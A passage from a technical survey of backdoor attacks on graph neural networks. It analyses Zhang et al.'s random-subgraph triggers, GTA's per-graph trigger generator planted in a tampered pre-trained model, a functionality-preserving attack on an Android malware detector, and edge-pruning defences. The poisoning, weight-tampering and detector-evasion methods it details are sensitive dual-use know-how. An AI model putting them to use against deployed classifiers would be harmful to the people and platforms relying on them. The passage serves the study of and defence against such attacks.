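Zhang et al.'s most informative experiment separates the effect of adding the trigger to training graphs from the effect of adding it to test graphs. They measured how often GIN assigned the target class to test graphs from other classes when the trigger was in neither dataset, in one of them, or in both.

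| Where the attacker inserts the trigger | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The first row is the clean model's ordinary error into the target class.

The second row shows results for the backdoored model on untouched graphs, which isolates the side effects of poisoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to lost accuracy, since in a two-class task any mistake on a fraudulent graph puts it in the legitimate class. On Twitter, lost accuracy explains only part of the increase. The backdoored model classified about 69 of the 245 fake accounts as genuine, compared with 47 for the clean model, an increase of 22. But its total errors on the test set rose by only about 10, judging by the two models' accuracy, so it must have made fewer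 mistakes on genuine accounts. The poisoned labels seem to have made the model more likely to predict "genuine" with or without a trigger.

The crude evasion attack in the third row varies a lot in strength between datasets. The trigger adds 5 points to the clean model's error on Twitter but 27 on COLLAB. Zhang and colleagues point out that the target class has the most training graphs in COLLAB (1,589 of 3,321), so the model tends to predict that class when it makes a mistake. Almost any change to a COLLAB graph may therefore help the attacker.

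The second and last rows use the same backdoored model and differ only in the test graphs, so the difference between them is the effect of the trigger. The trigger adds 33 points on Bitcoin, 54 on Twitter and 38 on COLLAB. The difference between the third and last rows is the effect of poisoning, which adds 23 points on COLLAB and more on Bitcoin and Twitter.

Some of the attack's success requires both poisoning and the test-time trigger, and the amount varies by dataset. On Twitter, poisoning alone adds 9 points to the baseline and the trigger alone adds 5. If the effects simply added up, the combined rate would be 33%, so the remaining 49 points come from the model having learned to respond to the trigger. The same calculation leaves 22 points on Bitcoin and only 11 on COLLAB. Adding percentages like this is rough, since rates can't exceed 100%, but it shows how different the three results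 are despite similar ASRs of 75% to 82%. The Twitter result is mostly a backdoor effect, while much of the COLLAB result could come from a biased classifier and a disruptive edit.

The last two rows use the same trigger, so the control is a fair test of what poisoning adds to this particular pattern. It is much weaker evidence about whether backdoors work better than evasion, because the attacker drew the pattern at random, without looking for one that the clean model would misclassify. A real evasion attacker should therefore do better than the third row. For example, the attack in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses a model's answers to repeated queries to decide which edges to change, and it succeeded 60% of the time against a GIN graph classifier. That figure comes from a separate experiment, so it can't be compared directly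 with Zhang and colleagues' results. A direct comparison would give both attackers the same graphs and the same number of edge changes, and let the evasion attacker optimise which edges to change.

### What the model learns to recognise

The attack does not seem to depend on the model memorising the trigger's exact shape. Zhang and colleagues tested this by drawing a new random subgraph for each poisoned training graph and each test graph, keeping only the size and density constant. On Twitter, the attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 82% for the fixed trigger, a difference of two or three graphs out of 245.

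They suspect that the random triggers are structurally similar and may even be isomorphic, meaning identical apart from node names. Isomorphism is plausible for the three-node trigger on Bitcoin, which has only three possible shapes with at least one edge. But it can't explain the Twitter result, because there are more than two million distinct shapes with 13 nodes and 62 edges, so two random draws will almost never match. The model must be using something coarser that the triggers share, such as an unusually dense group of nodes or a change in the pattern of degrees.

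Another experiment suggests that density matters. Zhang and colleagues randomly deleted edges from the Twitter graphs to give them various average densities between 0.1 and 0.5, then attacked them with a trigger of density 0.3. The attack generally succeeded less often as the graphs became denser, but its success rate also dipped at 0.3, where the graphs were as dense as the trigger, and recovered slightly at higher densities. Zhang and colleagues say the dip occurs because a trigger as dense as its surroundings is harder to distinguish from other subgraphs.

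A short calculation supports them. If the graph has density $d$, writing in a trigger of density $\rho$ changes the number of edges by an average of

$$(\rho - d)\,\frac{t(t-1)}{2}$$

With 13 nodes and $\rho = 0.3$, the attacker adds about 16 edges when $d$ is 0.1, removes about 16 when $d$ is 0.5, and on average leaves the count unchanged when $d$ is 0.3. In an average-sized network, 16 edges are 8% of the total at the lowest density but under 2% at the highest, which may also explain the overall decline. Density can't be the only cue, because success at 0.3 was only a local minimum. The trigger in this experiment was fixed, so the model could still learn something about its shape.

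The choice of nodes mattered a lot on Twitter. The attack succeeded 82% of the time when the attacker wrote the trigger over random nodes, 68% over the nodes with the most edges, 55% over those with the fewest, and 28% over the densest group he could find. The 28% matches the rate for graphs with no trigger in the training-only control, so the trigger appears to have had no effect there. This makes sense if the model responds to unusual density, because a trigger with 80% of its possible edges changes little when it replaces a group that is already about as dense.

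The 55% for low-degree nodes is harder to explain. These nodes probably have few edges among themselves, so the trigger should change them more than it changes random nodes. Perhaps the new edges only raise their degrees to levels that are common elsewhere in the network, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The choice of nodes made little difference on Bitcoin, where success ranged from 78% to 83%, or on COLLAB, where it ranged from 74% to 76%.

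Erdős-Rényi triggers also outperformed small-world and preferential-attachment triggers on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other two resemble natural subgraphs too closely. But the triggers also differ slightly in density. On Twitter, rounding $k$ up gives the preferential-attachment trigger 36 edges, whereas the Erdős-Rényi trigger averages 31. The extra edges bring its density closer to that of the graphs themselves, which could weaken it by making it look more like a natural subgraph.

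Later work with much smaller triggers also found that subgraphs other than the trigger can activate a backdoor. In *Motif-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) trained models with one small subgraph as the trigger and tested them with another. On AIDS, a dataset of small molecules, they poisoned the training data with a triangle. At test time, the triangle succeeded 84.1% of the time and a closed loop of four nodes succeeded 84.6% of the time. On a protein dataset, a complete four-node subgraph succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the trigger used in training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the complete subgraph contains the original trigger.

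A defender who searches the data for exact copies of one subgraph could therefore miss the attack. Ordinary graphs may also set off the backdoor if they contain a dense enough group of nodes, which could account for some of the errors in the training-only control.

### Other datasets and smaller triggers

The evidence in the original paper is fairly thin. On Bitcoin, a success rate measured on 110 graphs has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the five-point gap between the first two rows of the control could be due to chance. The clean Twitter classifier is 71% accurate, about as weak as the Bitcoin one. Because degree is the only node feature, the experiments don't show how the attack performs when a model can also use informative attributes such as account age or transaction size.

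Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, re-implemented the random-placement attack and tested it on two other datasets, keeping the original trigger density, relative trigger size and share of poisoned graphs. The original code was not public, so they could not compare the two implementations directly. Against GIN, the attack succeeded on 98% of molecules in Mutagenicity, a dataset for predicting whether a compound causes mutations, and on 100% of graphs of Facebook activity. Clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points on Mutagenicity and 3.9 points on the Facebook graphs.

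These rates are higher than those of Zhang and colleagues, probably because of the density of the graphs. Mutagenicity's molecules average about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, so six atoms picked at random have about one bond among them. A six-node trigger with a density of 0.8 has 12 edges, twice the number of bonds in a ring of six carbon atoms, as in benzene. On the Facebook data, the trigger contains roughly 150 edges, and the average graph has 269. In both datasets, the trigger should be easy for a model to detect.

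The attack did worse against GraphSAGE, succeeding 80% of the time on the molecules and 64% on the Facebook graphs. Xu and colleagues suggest that GIN learns the trigger better because it can represent graph structure more precisely. That fits with GIN adding neighbours' features where GraphSAGE averages them, since an average hides how many neighbours a node has, and the trigger adds edges. Xu and colleagues did not report how often a clean model assigns the triggered graphs to the target class, so it is unclear how much of these success rates comes from poisoning.

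Xu and colleagues also used GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates which parts of a graph most influence a prediction, to decide where to put the trigger. For GIN, writing the trigger over the least important nodes worked about as well as random placement, with 98% and 100% success. Using the most important nodes gave 94% and 95%. An attacker can therefore avoid changing the most influential part of a graph, which they expect to make the trigger harder to detect.

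The attack is much less reliable with smaller triggers. In their comparison of attacks, Zheng and colleagues limited triggers to four nodes and poisoned 10% of the training graphs, twice Zhang and colleagues' default. Across four datasets and three architectures, the random Erdős-Rényi trigger's success rate ranged from 14% to 95% and averaged 56%. The lowest rate was for a GCN trained on DBLP_v1, a dataset of publication records. Its graphs average only 10 or 11 nodes, so the trigger usually failed even though it made up more than a third of a typical graph. Several of the small patterns that a random draw might produce are already common in that dataset.

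The choice of subgraph accounts for much of the shortfall. Zheng and colleagues counted how often each possible three-node and four-node subgraph occurs in the data, and found that the rare or absent ones usually make better triggers. Choosing the trigger this way, but still placing it at random, raised the average over the same twelve cases to 77%. Choosing the position as well raised it to 84%, but that requires confidence scores from the target model, which Zhang and colleagues' attacker doesn't have. Counting subgraphs is less demanding, because 5% of the data gives nearly the same counts as the whole.

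They also found that a subgraph works better as a trigger if it is more common in the target class than in other classes. On DBLP_v1, the best trigger for the GCN occurs about 33 times per graph in the target class and 9 times in the other. Part of such a trigger's success may come from evasion, since adding a pattern typical of the target class could mislead a clean model too. Their results don't include a test of the trigger on a clean model, which would settle this.

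### Labels and edges the attacker must control

The attacker in the original experiments also changes labels, but only on about half of the 5% of training graphs he poisons. He picks these graphs at random from the whole training set, so the other half already belong to the target class and keep a correct label. On the Twitter dataset, about 25 of 987 graphs end up with false labels, which anyone could find by checking the labels against reliable records. Xu and colleagues named an attack with correct labels as future work in 2021. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) describes a later one that combines correct labels with a careful choice of which graphs to poison.

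The requirement to overwrite connections is harder to meet. To put the trigger into a Twitter network, the attacker has to add or remove links among 13 randomly chosen accounts, most of which belong to other people. In the Bitcoin graphs, the edges are payments that have already happened, so he can't delete one from the real transaction history. Zhang and colleagues assume that he can edit his test graphs freely, which is reasonable if he submits the graph himself but less so if a platform builds it from its own records.

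Khan and colleagues report that almost all backdoor attacks on graph classification still replace part of the graph in this way. Their attack has the same data-only threat model and also uses Erdős-Rényi triggers, but it attaches the trigger as new nodes and leaves the existing structure in place. They chose this because they wanted several triggers in one model, each with its own target class, and overwriting distorted the graphs so much that the triggers interfered with one another. Attaching new nodes, such as fake accounts, should also be easier in practice. Their success rates are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' because Khan and colleagues insert the trigger into every test graph, including those already in the target class.

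## Triggers generated for each graph: Xi et al.

On the Twitter networks, the success of Zhang and colleagues' trigger depended heavily on its location, apparently because a fixed pattern is easier to distinguish from some surroundings than from others. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues replaced the fixed pattern with a small neural network that generates a new trigger for each graph. They call the attack GTA, for "graph trojaning attack".

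Their paper appeared online in June 2020, the same month as Zhang and colleagues', and they presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. Both groups claim the first backdoor attack on GNNs, but their attackers have very different access. Zhang and colleagues' attacker alters some training data and leaves the training to the victim, whereas GTA's attacker alters the model's weights.

### A tampered pre-trained model

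Developers with little labelled data often start from a GNN that someone else has trained on a related task. This pre-trained GNN, $f$, turns a graph into an embedding, a vector that summarises the graph. The developer adds a classifier, $h$, that maps embeddings to labels, and trains the combination on data for the new task (fine-tuning). The prediction for a graph $G$ is then $h(f(G))$.

In GTA, the attacker supplies the pre-trained model:

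1. He takes a clean GNN with weights $\theta_\circ$ and changes them to $\theta$, while training a trigger generator to match.
2. He releases the altered GNN and keeps the generator.
3. The victim adds a classifier and fine-tunes on clean data.
4. To attack a graph, the attacker runs the generator on it and inserts the trigger that comes out.

He wants the finished system to satisfy two conditions:

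$$h(f_\theta(m(G; g_t))) = y_t, \qquad h(f_\theta(G)) = h(f_{\theta_\circ}(G))$$

Here $g_t$ is the trigger and $m$ is a "mixing function" that inserts it into $G$. The left-hand condition requires every graph with a trigger to get the target class $y_t$, and the right-hand condition requires graphs without a trigger to get the same label that the clean GNN gives them.

The attacker needs a small labelled sample from the victim's task but does not need to know which classifier the victim will use. In the experiments that transfer a model from one dataset to another, the attacker has 1% of the downstream data, which is at most 20 graphs for the AIDS dataset of 2,000 molecules.

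The victim's own data can be clean, so checking it for false labels or odd subgraphs would not reveal the attack. But GTA only works on people who download a model from a source the attacker controls or can impersonate, so it poses no threat to a bank that trains its fraud detector from scratch.

The backdoor may survive fine-tuning on clean data, as the toy fraud detector from earlier suggests. Clean accounts never change its weight $w$, so if the victim starts from the attacker's $w = 6$, fine-tuning on them leaves the backdoor in place. In a real GNN, ordinary graphs share some features with the trigger, so fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor, and researchers have to measure how much of it survives.

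### Two losses on embeddings

The attacker cannot optimise the victim's predictions directly, because he does not know $h$. Xi and colleagues therefore define both of his goals in terms of embeddings. The attack loss is

$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \mathbb{E}_{G \in \mathcal{D}[\setminus y_t],\ G' \in \mathcal{D}[y_t]}\ \big\| f_\theta(m(G; g_t)) - f_\theta(G') \big\|$$

where $\mathcal{D}[y_t]$ contains the attacker's sample graphs from the target class and $\mathcal{D}[\setminus y_t]$ contains the rest. In words, it is the average distance between the embedding of a triggered graph and the embedding of a genuine target-class graph. Because the average runs over all target-class graphs, lowering it moves triggered graphs towards the middle of that class.

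The retention loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ret}} = \mathbb{E}_{G \in \mathcal{D}}\ \big\| f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_\circ}(G) \big\|$$

which is the average distance between a clean graph's embedding in the altered GNN and its embedding in the original. Keeping this low preserves clean accuracy. It also means that the victim's classifier will come out much as it would have with the clean GNN, since it trains on nearly the same embeddings.

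Suppose a GNN places inactive compounds near the point (0, 0) and active ones near (4, 0). The attacker trains it to place inactive compounds at about (3.9, 0) if they contain a trigger. The victim, who has never seen a triggered compound, trains a classifier to separate the two clusters. The classifier might draw a straight line halfway between them or copy the label of the nearest known compound, and in either case it will label the triggered compound active. It would have to draw a boundary between 3.9 and 4 to resist the attack, and nothing in the clean data would lead it to do that.

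More generally, if $h$ assigns the target class to everything within a distance $r$ of some target-class embedding, then it assigns that class to any triggered graph whose embedding lies within $r$ of that point. This holds for any classifier, but it does not guarantee that the whole attack succeeds, because fine-tuning may move the embeddings and the attack loss only controls an average.

Xi and colleagues tested the idea by changing the classifier. They report success rates of 99.5% with naive Bayes, 94.0% with gradient boosting and 90.1% with a random forest, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. The success rate may be lower with a random forest because decision trees split the data at thresholds on single coordinates, so two embeddings that are close together can still fall on different sides of a split.

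### Training the model and the generator together

The best trigger depends on the model's weights, and the weights depend on which triggers the model has trained on. Xi and colleagues write this as a bilevel problem, with $\omega$ for the generator's weights:

$$\min_\omega\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*(\omega), \omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, \omega)$$

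It has the same form as the poisoning problem of Dai, Lin and colleagues, but in theirs the inner line represents training that the victim will do later, on an architecture the attacker has to guess. In GTA the attacker does this training himself, so he knows the model his triggers will be used on, except for any changes from fine-tuning.

The retention loss alone cannot create a backdoor. If it covered only clean graphs, as in the formula above, the attacker could reduce it to zero by leaving the weights at $\theta_\circ$. The GNN must also be trained on graphs with triggers. In the slides for the paper, Xi and colleagues describe this step as adding triggers to graphs from outside the target class and training the GNN on the poisoned set. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes GTA as applying both constraints while training the GNN, one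 to clean graphs and the other to triggered ones.

GTA approximates a solution by alternating between the two levels. It keeps the generator fixed while it updates the GNN, then keeps the GNN fixed while it updates the generator. For the generator's update, it looks one training step ahead, to the weights

$$\theta' = \theta - \xi\, \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, \omega)$$

where $\xi$ is the step size, and measures the attack loss on this slightly later model. By the chain rule, the gradient for the generator is

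$$\nabla_\omega \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta', \omega)\ -\ \xi\, \nabla^2_{\omega,\theta}\, \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, \omega)\ \nabla_{\theta'} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta', \omega)$$

The term before the minus sign measures how a change to the trigger would change the embedding if the weights stayed at $\theta'$. An evasion attacker computes the same thing. The term after the minus sign measures how a change to the trigger would alter what the model learns in its next step, and whether that would help the attack. An evasion attacker doesn't need this term because he can't affect training. The term is zero if the GNN trains only on clean graphs, since $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ then does not depend on the trigger.

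*GraphBackdoor*, the code that Xi, Pang, Ji and Wang released with the paper, uses a simpler version of the same alternation. It starts from a copy of a clean model and draws a sample of training graphs to poison. By default, it then repeats three steps up to four times before drawing a new sample: it trains the generators, writes their triggers into the sample and trains the GNN on the result. However, its loss is on the predicted labels instead of the embeddings, which according to the documentation works about as well and is much easier to implement. This may be true when the attacker knows the classifier, but a loss on labels gives him less reason to expect success with a classifier he has never seen. The documentation also includes an invitation to other researchers to use the code for comparisons, so results for "GTA" in later papers may refer to the simplified version.

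### Where the trigger goes and what it looks like

The mixing function replaces part of the graph with the trigger. Given a trigger, it looks for the subgraph with the same number of nodes that is most similar to it:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \subset G,\ |g| = |g_t|} d(g, g_t)$$

where $d$ measures how different two subgraphs are. It then puts $g_t$ in place of $g^*$ and keeps the links to the rest of the graph. The aim is to change the graph as little as possible.

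By contrast, the trigger used by Zhang and colleagues failed when it replaced a part of the graph that already resembled it. GTA's trigger probably works despite the closer match because it includes node features as well as edges, and because the attacker trains the model to respond to it wherever it appears.

The search can be slow. Program call graphs in WinMal, a dataset of Windows software that Xi and colleagues used, have 782 nodes on average, and there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five nodes from a graph of that size. *GraphBackdoor* avoids the search by writing the trigger into a region chosen beforehand.

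The generator has two stages. A graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, first computes an encoding $z_i$ for every node, which reflects the node's features and its surroundings. The second stage converts the encodings of the nodes to be replaced into the trigger's edges and features:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{sim}(\phi_\omega(z_i), \phi_\omega(z_j)) \geq 0.5\big], \qquad \tilde X_i = \sigma(W z_i + b)$$

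The formula on the left transforms each encoding with learned weights and connects two nodes if the results are similar enough. The one on the right computes node $i$'s new features directly from its encoding, with learned weights $W$ and $b$.

Suppose similarity is measured by cosine, and three nodes have the transformed encodings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The similarity is 0.8 between nodes 1 and 2, 0.6 between nodes 2 and 3, and 0 between nodes 1 and 3, so the trigger is the chain 1–2–3. If the third node's transformed encoding in another graph is (0.6, 0.8), its similarity is 0.6 to node 1 and 0.96 to node 2, so the same generator produces a triangle.

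By default, *GraphBackdoor* passes the generator's output through a sigmoid, a smooth function with values between 0 and 1, and uses 0.5 as the threshold for an edge. A small change in the generator's weights usually leaves every edge as it was, so the gradient through a hard threshold is zero. The attacker therefore needs a smooth substitute for the threshold while training the generator.

The mixing function and the generator also depend on each other, because the generator needs the nodes it will replace as input and the mixing function needs a trigger to compare those nodes with. The attacker therefore has to start with some choice of nodes and refine it, unless he fixes the region in advance, as the released code does.

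### Results against universal triggers

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two weaker versions that use the same trigger for every graph. The first uses a complete subgraph, in which every pair of nodes is connected, and optimises only the node features. The second also optimises the edges. Both triggers are stronger than a random subgraph. The comparison shows separately how much the attacker gains by optimising the edges and by tailoring the trigger to each graph.

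In this table, "Toxicant → AIDS" means that the GNN was pre-trained on Toxicant, a dataset of about 10,300 chemical compounds, and then used to classify the molecules in AIDS. Where a graph classification row names only one dataset, that dataset was used for both pre-training and classification. Fingerprint contains human fingerprints represented as graphs. In the Bitcoin and Facebook rows, the GNN classifies nodes in a single large graph, so this Bitcoin task differs from the one in Zhang et al.

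| Task | Complete subgraph, shared | Optimised subgraph, shared | GTA | GTA's loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 84.4% | 87.2% | 100% | 0.9 |
| WinMal | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 0.0 |
| Toxicant → AIDS | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 1.4 |
| AIDS → Toxicant | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 0.4 |
| ChEMBL → AIDS | 92.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 1.2 |
| ChEMBL → Toxicant | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% | 0.1 |
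| Bitcoin (nodes) | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% | 0.9 |
| Facebook (nodes) | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 2.4 |

Tailoring the trigger to each graph raises the attack success rate by 1.5 to 21 percentage points over the best shared trigger. The gain is small on AIDS, where the best shared trigger already succeeds at least 95% of the time. It is larger on Toxicant, where the success rate rises from 85.5% to 99.8% when the GNN was pretrained on AIDS. An attacker who controls the model's weights can therefore often succeed with a shared trigger, provided it is optimised.

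In the two ChEMBL rows, the attacker starts from an off-the-shelf GNN pre-trained on a large database of bioactive compounds. The attack succeeds nearly as often as it does with the GNNs that Xi and colleagues pre-trained on Toxicant and AIDS. This makes the threat more practical, because the attacker can tamper with a popular model and pass on the altered copy instead of having to produce a useful model himself.

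All three attacks do worse on nodes than on whole graphs, and the largest gain from adaptive triggers is also on nodes, in the Bitcoin dataset. One likely reason is that ordinary neighbours dilute the trigger, so one that suits a node with three neighbours may be too weak for a node with fifty. Facebook is the hardest case, and even GTA fails there in nearly a third of attempts.

Deeper GNNs were slightly easier to attack. GTA's success rate rose from 95.4% with one layer to 99.1% with three. A deeper model has more weights for fitting the trigger and carries the trigger's influence further across the graph. Either could explain this small increase.

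With a random forest as the classifier, the shared optimised trigger reached 88.0%, only two points below GTA. An adaptive trigger can therefore lose some of its advantage when the victim chooses a classifier the attacker didn't expect.

These success rates are harder to interpret because the tables do not show how often the original, untampered GNN assigns the triggered graphs to the target class. The clean models for the molecule tasks classify 90% to 95% of ordinary graphs correctly, but that is little evidence of how they respond to a trigger designed to resemble the target class.

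The *GraphBackdoor* code computes its attack success rate over all triggered test graphs, including those that already belong to the target class, and reports the rate for the remaining graphs separately as the "flip rate". If a fifth of the test graphs belong to the target class and keep that label, and the trigger works on 90% of the others, the code records a success rate of 92%. If the paper's figures use the same method, they are somewhat higher than they would be under the definition used for Zhang and colleagues' results.

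### An Android malware detector

In most of these experiments the attacker edits the graph directly. This is a simplification, because a malware author submits a program and the detector extracts the graph from it. Xi and colleagues set out three conditions for a realistic attack: some change to the original program must produce the desired change in the graph, the modified program must still do what it did before, and the attack should avoid visible differences in the program's behaviour where possible.

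They tested GTA under these conditions on a GNN that detects Android malware from call graphs, in which nodes are functions and an edge means that one function calls another. Deleting a call could easily break the app, while adding one is safer if it has no harmful side effects. The attacker therefore has fewer possible edits than in an unrestricted graph.

| Information the detector uses | Function preserved | Any edit to the graph |
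|---|---|---|
| Calls only | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| Calls and node features | 96.2% | 100% |

The restrictions lowered the attack's success rate by three or four percentage points and clean accuracy by about one. This is the best evidence in the paper that GTA could work outside a graph dataset, but the test used only about 200 apps in total. Every percentage reported for it matches a whole number of apps out of 106, so the difference between 94.3% and 97.2% is probably only three apps (100 versus 103).

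The 106 apps are also about half of the dataset, which suggests that the success rate covers all the test apps, not just the malicious ones. If half of the 106 were harmless and the detector still labeled them harmless, they would account for 53 of the 100 successes. The attack would then have worked on 47 of the 53 malicious apps, or 89%, which would still be a serious failure for a malware detector.

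The same conditions are harder to meet in other domains. A chemist cannot replace five atoms in a molecule with any pattern the generator proposes and expect the result to exist. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, object in particular that GTA does not constrain the trigger's node features. In the AIDS dataset, for example, these features include an atom's charge, and the generator's formula allows charges that no atom could have. A simple check for impossible values would expose such a trigger.

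Dong and colleagues' own attack keeps each feature within its normal range and type, and limits how far the altered graph may differ from the original. They report that it still succeeds at a high rate, so adaptive attacks may not need unrealistic features like GTA's. But they were promoting a competing method, and a molecule can be chemically impossible even when each of its features is within its normal range.

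### When the attacker controls only the data

GTA's results depend on control of the weights. Yang and colleagues tested what happens without it. They used GTA's generator to poison about 5% of the training data, working from a surrogate model, and then trained new GNNs from scratch on the result. They compared it with Zhang and colleagues' fixed subgraph and with their own attack, TRAP. When the surrogate and the victim were both GCNs, the success rates were:

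| Dataset | Fixed subgraph | GTA | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN (molecules) | 84% | 94% | 96% |
| Fingerprint | 30% | 68% | 72% |
| PROTEINS | 33% | 41% | 78% |
| WinMal | 49% | 12% | 76% |

The largest change is on WinMal, where GTA succeeded 100% of the time in Xi and colleagues' experiment but only 12% of the time when Yang and colleagues used it as a data-poisoning attack on a GCN. Xi and colleagues had used GraphSAGE for that dataset, but Yang and colleagues' success rate on GraphSAGE was almost as low, at 16%. Their clean GCN misclassifies 17% of ordinary WinMal graphs, so the trigger may have had no effect on it.

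The trigger's size probably contributed. Yang and colleagues gave it five nodes, more than half of an average Fingerprint graph but less than 1% of an average WinMal graph. An attacker who runs the training can increase the weight of triggered graphs until the model responds to such a small trigger, but one who controls only 5% of the data depends on the model learning it during the victim's training.

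The comparison is not entirely fair to GTA, which Xi and colleagues did not design for this use, and Yang and colleagues had an interest in TRAP's success. The samples also look small, since GTA's WinMal percentages correspond to fractions such as 4 out of 34 and 5 out of 31. Individual figures could be off by several points, but sampling error cannot explain a fall from 100% to 12%. GTA's published success rates apply to a tampered model and are weak evidence of how well its triggers work through poisoned data.

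### Evasion against a prepared model

GTA optimises the trigger for each input, one of the features that seemed to separate evasion from backdoors. This takes little computation once the generator is trained. Each new target requires one pass through a small network and a search for the best location, with no queries to the victim's model. An evasion attacker could train a generator in the same way, but he would have to find changes that fool a model he cannot alter.

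Pang and Ji, who co-wrote the GTA paper, had already helped formulate the joint objective for evasion and poisoning described earlier, and GTA fits it closely. The mixing function limits the change to the input ($\epsilon$), and the retention loss limits the change to the model ($\delta$). Unlike a conventional backdoor, GTA adapts the perturbation to each input.

It is therefore unclear how much of GTA's success comes from tampering. Running the finished generator against the original weights $\theta_\circ$ would show how often its triggers fool a clean model. A stricter test would train a second generator with the same trigger size while keeping the weights frozen at $\theta_\circ$ (the case $\delta = 0$). This would be a pure evasion attack, and the difference between its success rate and GTA's would measure what the attacker gains by changing the weights. The paper's main results include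 neither comparison.

TRAP needs this test even more, because Yang and colleagues produce its triggers with what is essentially an evasion attack. They train a surrogate GCN on clean data and compute how a change to each possible edge would affect the loss for the target class. For a pair of nodes $u$ and $v$, the score is

$$S(u, v) = \nabla_{uv} \cdot (2a_{uv} - 1)$$

where $\nabla_{uv}$ is the gradient and $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The intended rule is to delete edges whose removal would lower the loss and add edges whose presence would lower it, and TRAP makes the five changes with the highest scores. This is very close to GradArgmax, except that it picks all the edges at once. The altered graphs become poisoned training data with the target class as their label, and the attacker alters test graphs in the same way. Some of those graphs might well fool a clean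 model, since that is what the procedure optimises for.

Adaptive triggers also make it harder to find a backdoor by looking for a repeated subgraph. Because one generator produces them all, they may still share some coarse property, as Zhang and colleagues' varying random subgraphs seem to have done. The adaptive triggers' embeddings should also be alike, since the attack loss moves them all towards the same region. Xi and colleagues tried one detector that looks for a common weakness of this kind, Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class. Later attacks on node classification kept the generator but trained it for an attacker who can only poison the data.

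## Backdoors in node classification

When the data are one large graph, such as a social network, the attacker alters individual nodes instead of separate training graphs. He chooses some nodes in the training graph, links a few new nodes to each as a trigger, and labels the chosen nodes with the target class. After the victim trains a model on this graph, the attacker links trigger nodes to any node he wants misclassified. He leaves the existing edges alone, so on a social network he needs only fake accounts and links from them to real ones. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work, by contrast, had to rewrite the links among 13 people's accounts.

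Attackers often poison nodes that have no label. In UGBA ("unnoticeable graph backdoor attack"), published in 2023 by Dai, Lin and colleagues, the attacker chooses unlabelled nodes and gives them false labels. Dai, Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who files false reports about other users. The attacker knows the training data but not the victim's architecture, and can poison only a limited number of nodes.

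### How many nodes the early attacks needed

Dai, Lin and colleagues first measured how earlier attacks perform under these conditions. They used OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers in 40 subject classes, with three-node triggers and GraphSAGE as the victim. Two of the attacks use a random subgraph, as Zhang and colleagues did. SBA-Samp gives the trigger nodes features sampled from real nodes, and SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution fitted to real nodes. The third attack is GTA, with its generator retrained for an attacker who can only poison data. These are the attack success rates:

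| Poisoned nodes | 80 | 240 | 400 | 800 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 0.06% | 1.7% | 10.8% | 34.5% | 75.5% |
| SBA-Gen | 0.08% | 18.1% | 32.1% | 54.3% | 85.9% |
| GTA | 37.4% | 62.4% | 72.4% | 82.7% | 94.8% |

A budget of 2,400 is 1.4% of the papers, but only about a tenth of the papers have labels in these experiments, so one label in eight would be false. An average class has about 420 labelled papers. The attack would make a target class of that size nearly seven times as large, which anyone who counted the labels would notice.

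The table also helps separate backdoor effects from evasion. With 80 poisoned nodes, the model is close to a clean one, and the random triggers cause almost no nodes to be classified as the target class. Nearly all of their success with more poisoned nodes must therefore come from poisoning. GTA's 37% at the same budget of 80 nodes is harder to interpret, because an optimised trigger might fool a clean model too. The exact rates for the random triggers are uncertain, since the paper's next experiment reports 61.0% and 70.8% for them at 2,400 nodes.

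### Pruning dissimilar edges

The first countermeasure relies on homophily. In the early attacks, a trigger node has no particular resemblance to the node it joins, so the edge between them stands out. Dai, Lin and colleagues measure resemblance by cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\, \|x_v\|}$$

which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Their defence, Prune, deletes the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity. A stricter version, Prune+LD, also discards the labels of the nodes at either end of those edges, because a poisoned node keeps its false label after losing its trigger.

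With 2,400 poisoned nodes, the defences had these effects:

| | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp, success rate | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| SBA-Gen, success rate | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| GTA, success rate | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |
| Clean model, accuracy | 65.5% | 62.2% | 62.6% |

The strongest attack suffers most. GTA's generator optimises only for success, so nothing keeps its features close to those of the surrounding nodes.

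Dai, Lin and colleagues call Prune's effect on accuracy negligible. Backdoored models lose about one percentage point, but a clean model loses three, and a defender who doesn't know whether anyone has attacked has to accept the risk of that larger loss. Most of the edges Prune deletes also don't belong to triggers. It removes about 75,000 of the training graph's roughly 750,000 edges, while 2,400 three-node triggers contain at most 9,600, including the edges that attach them to the graph.

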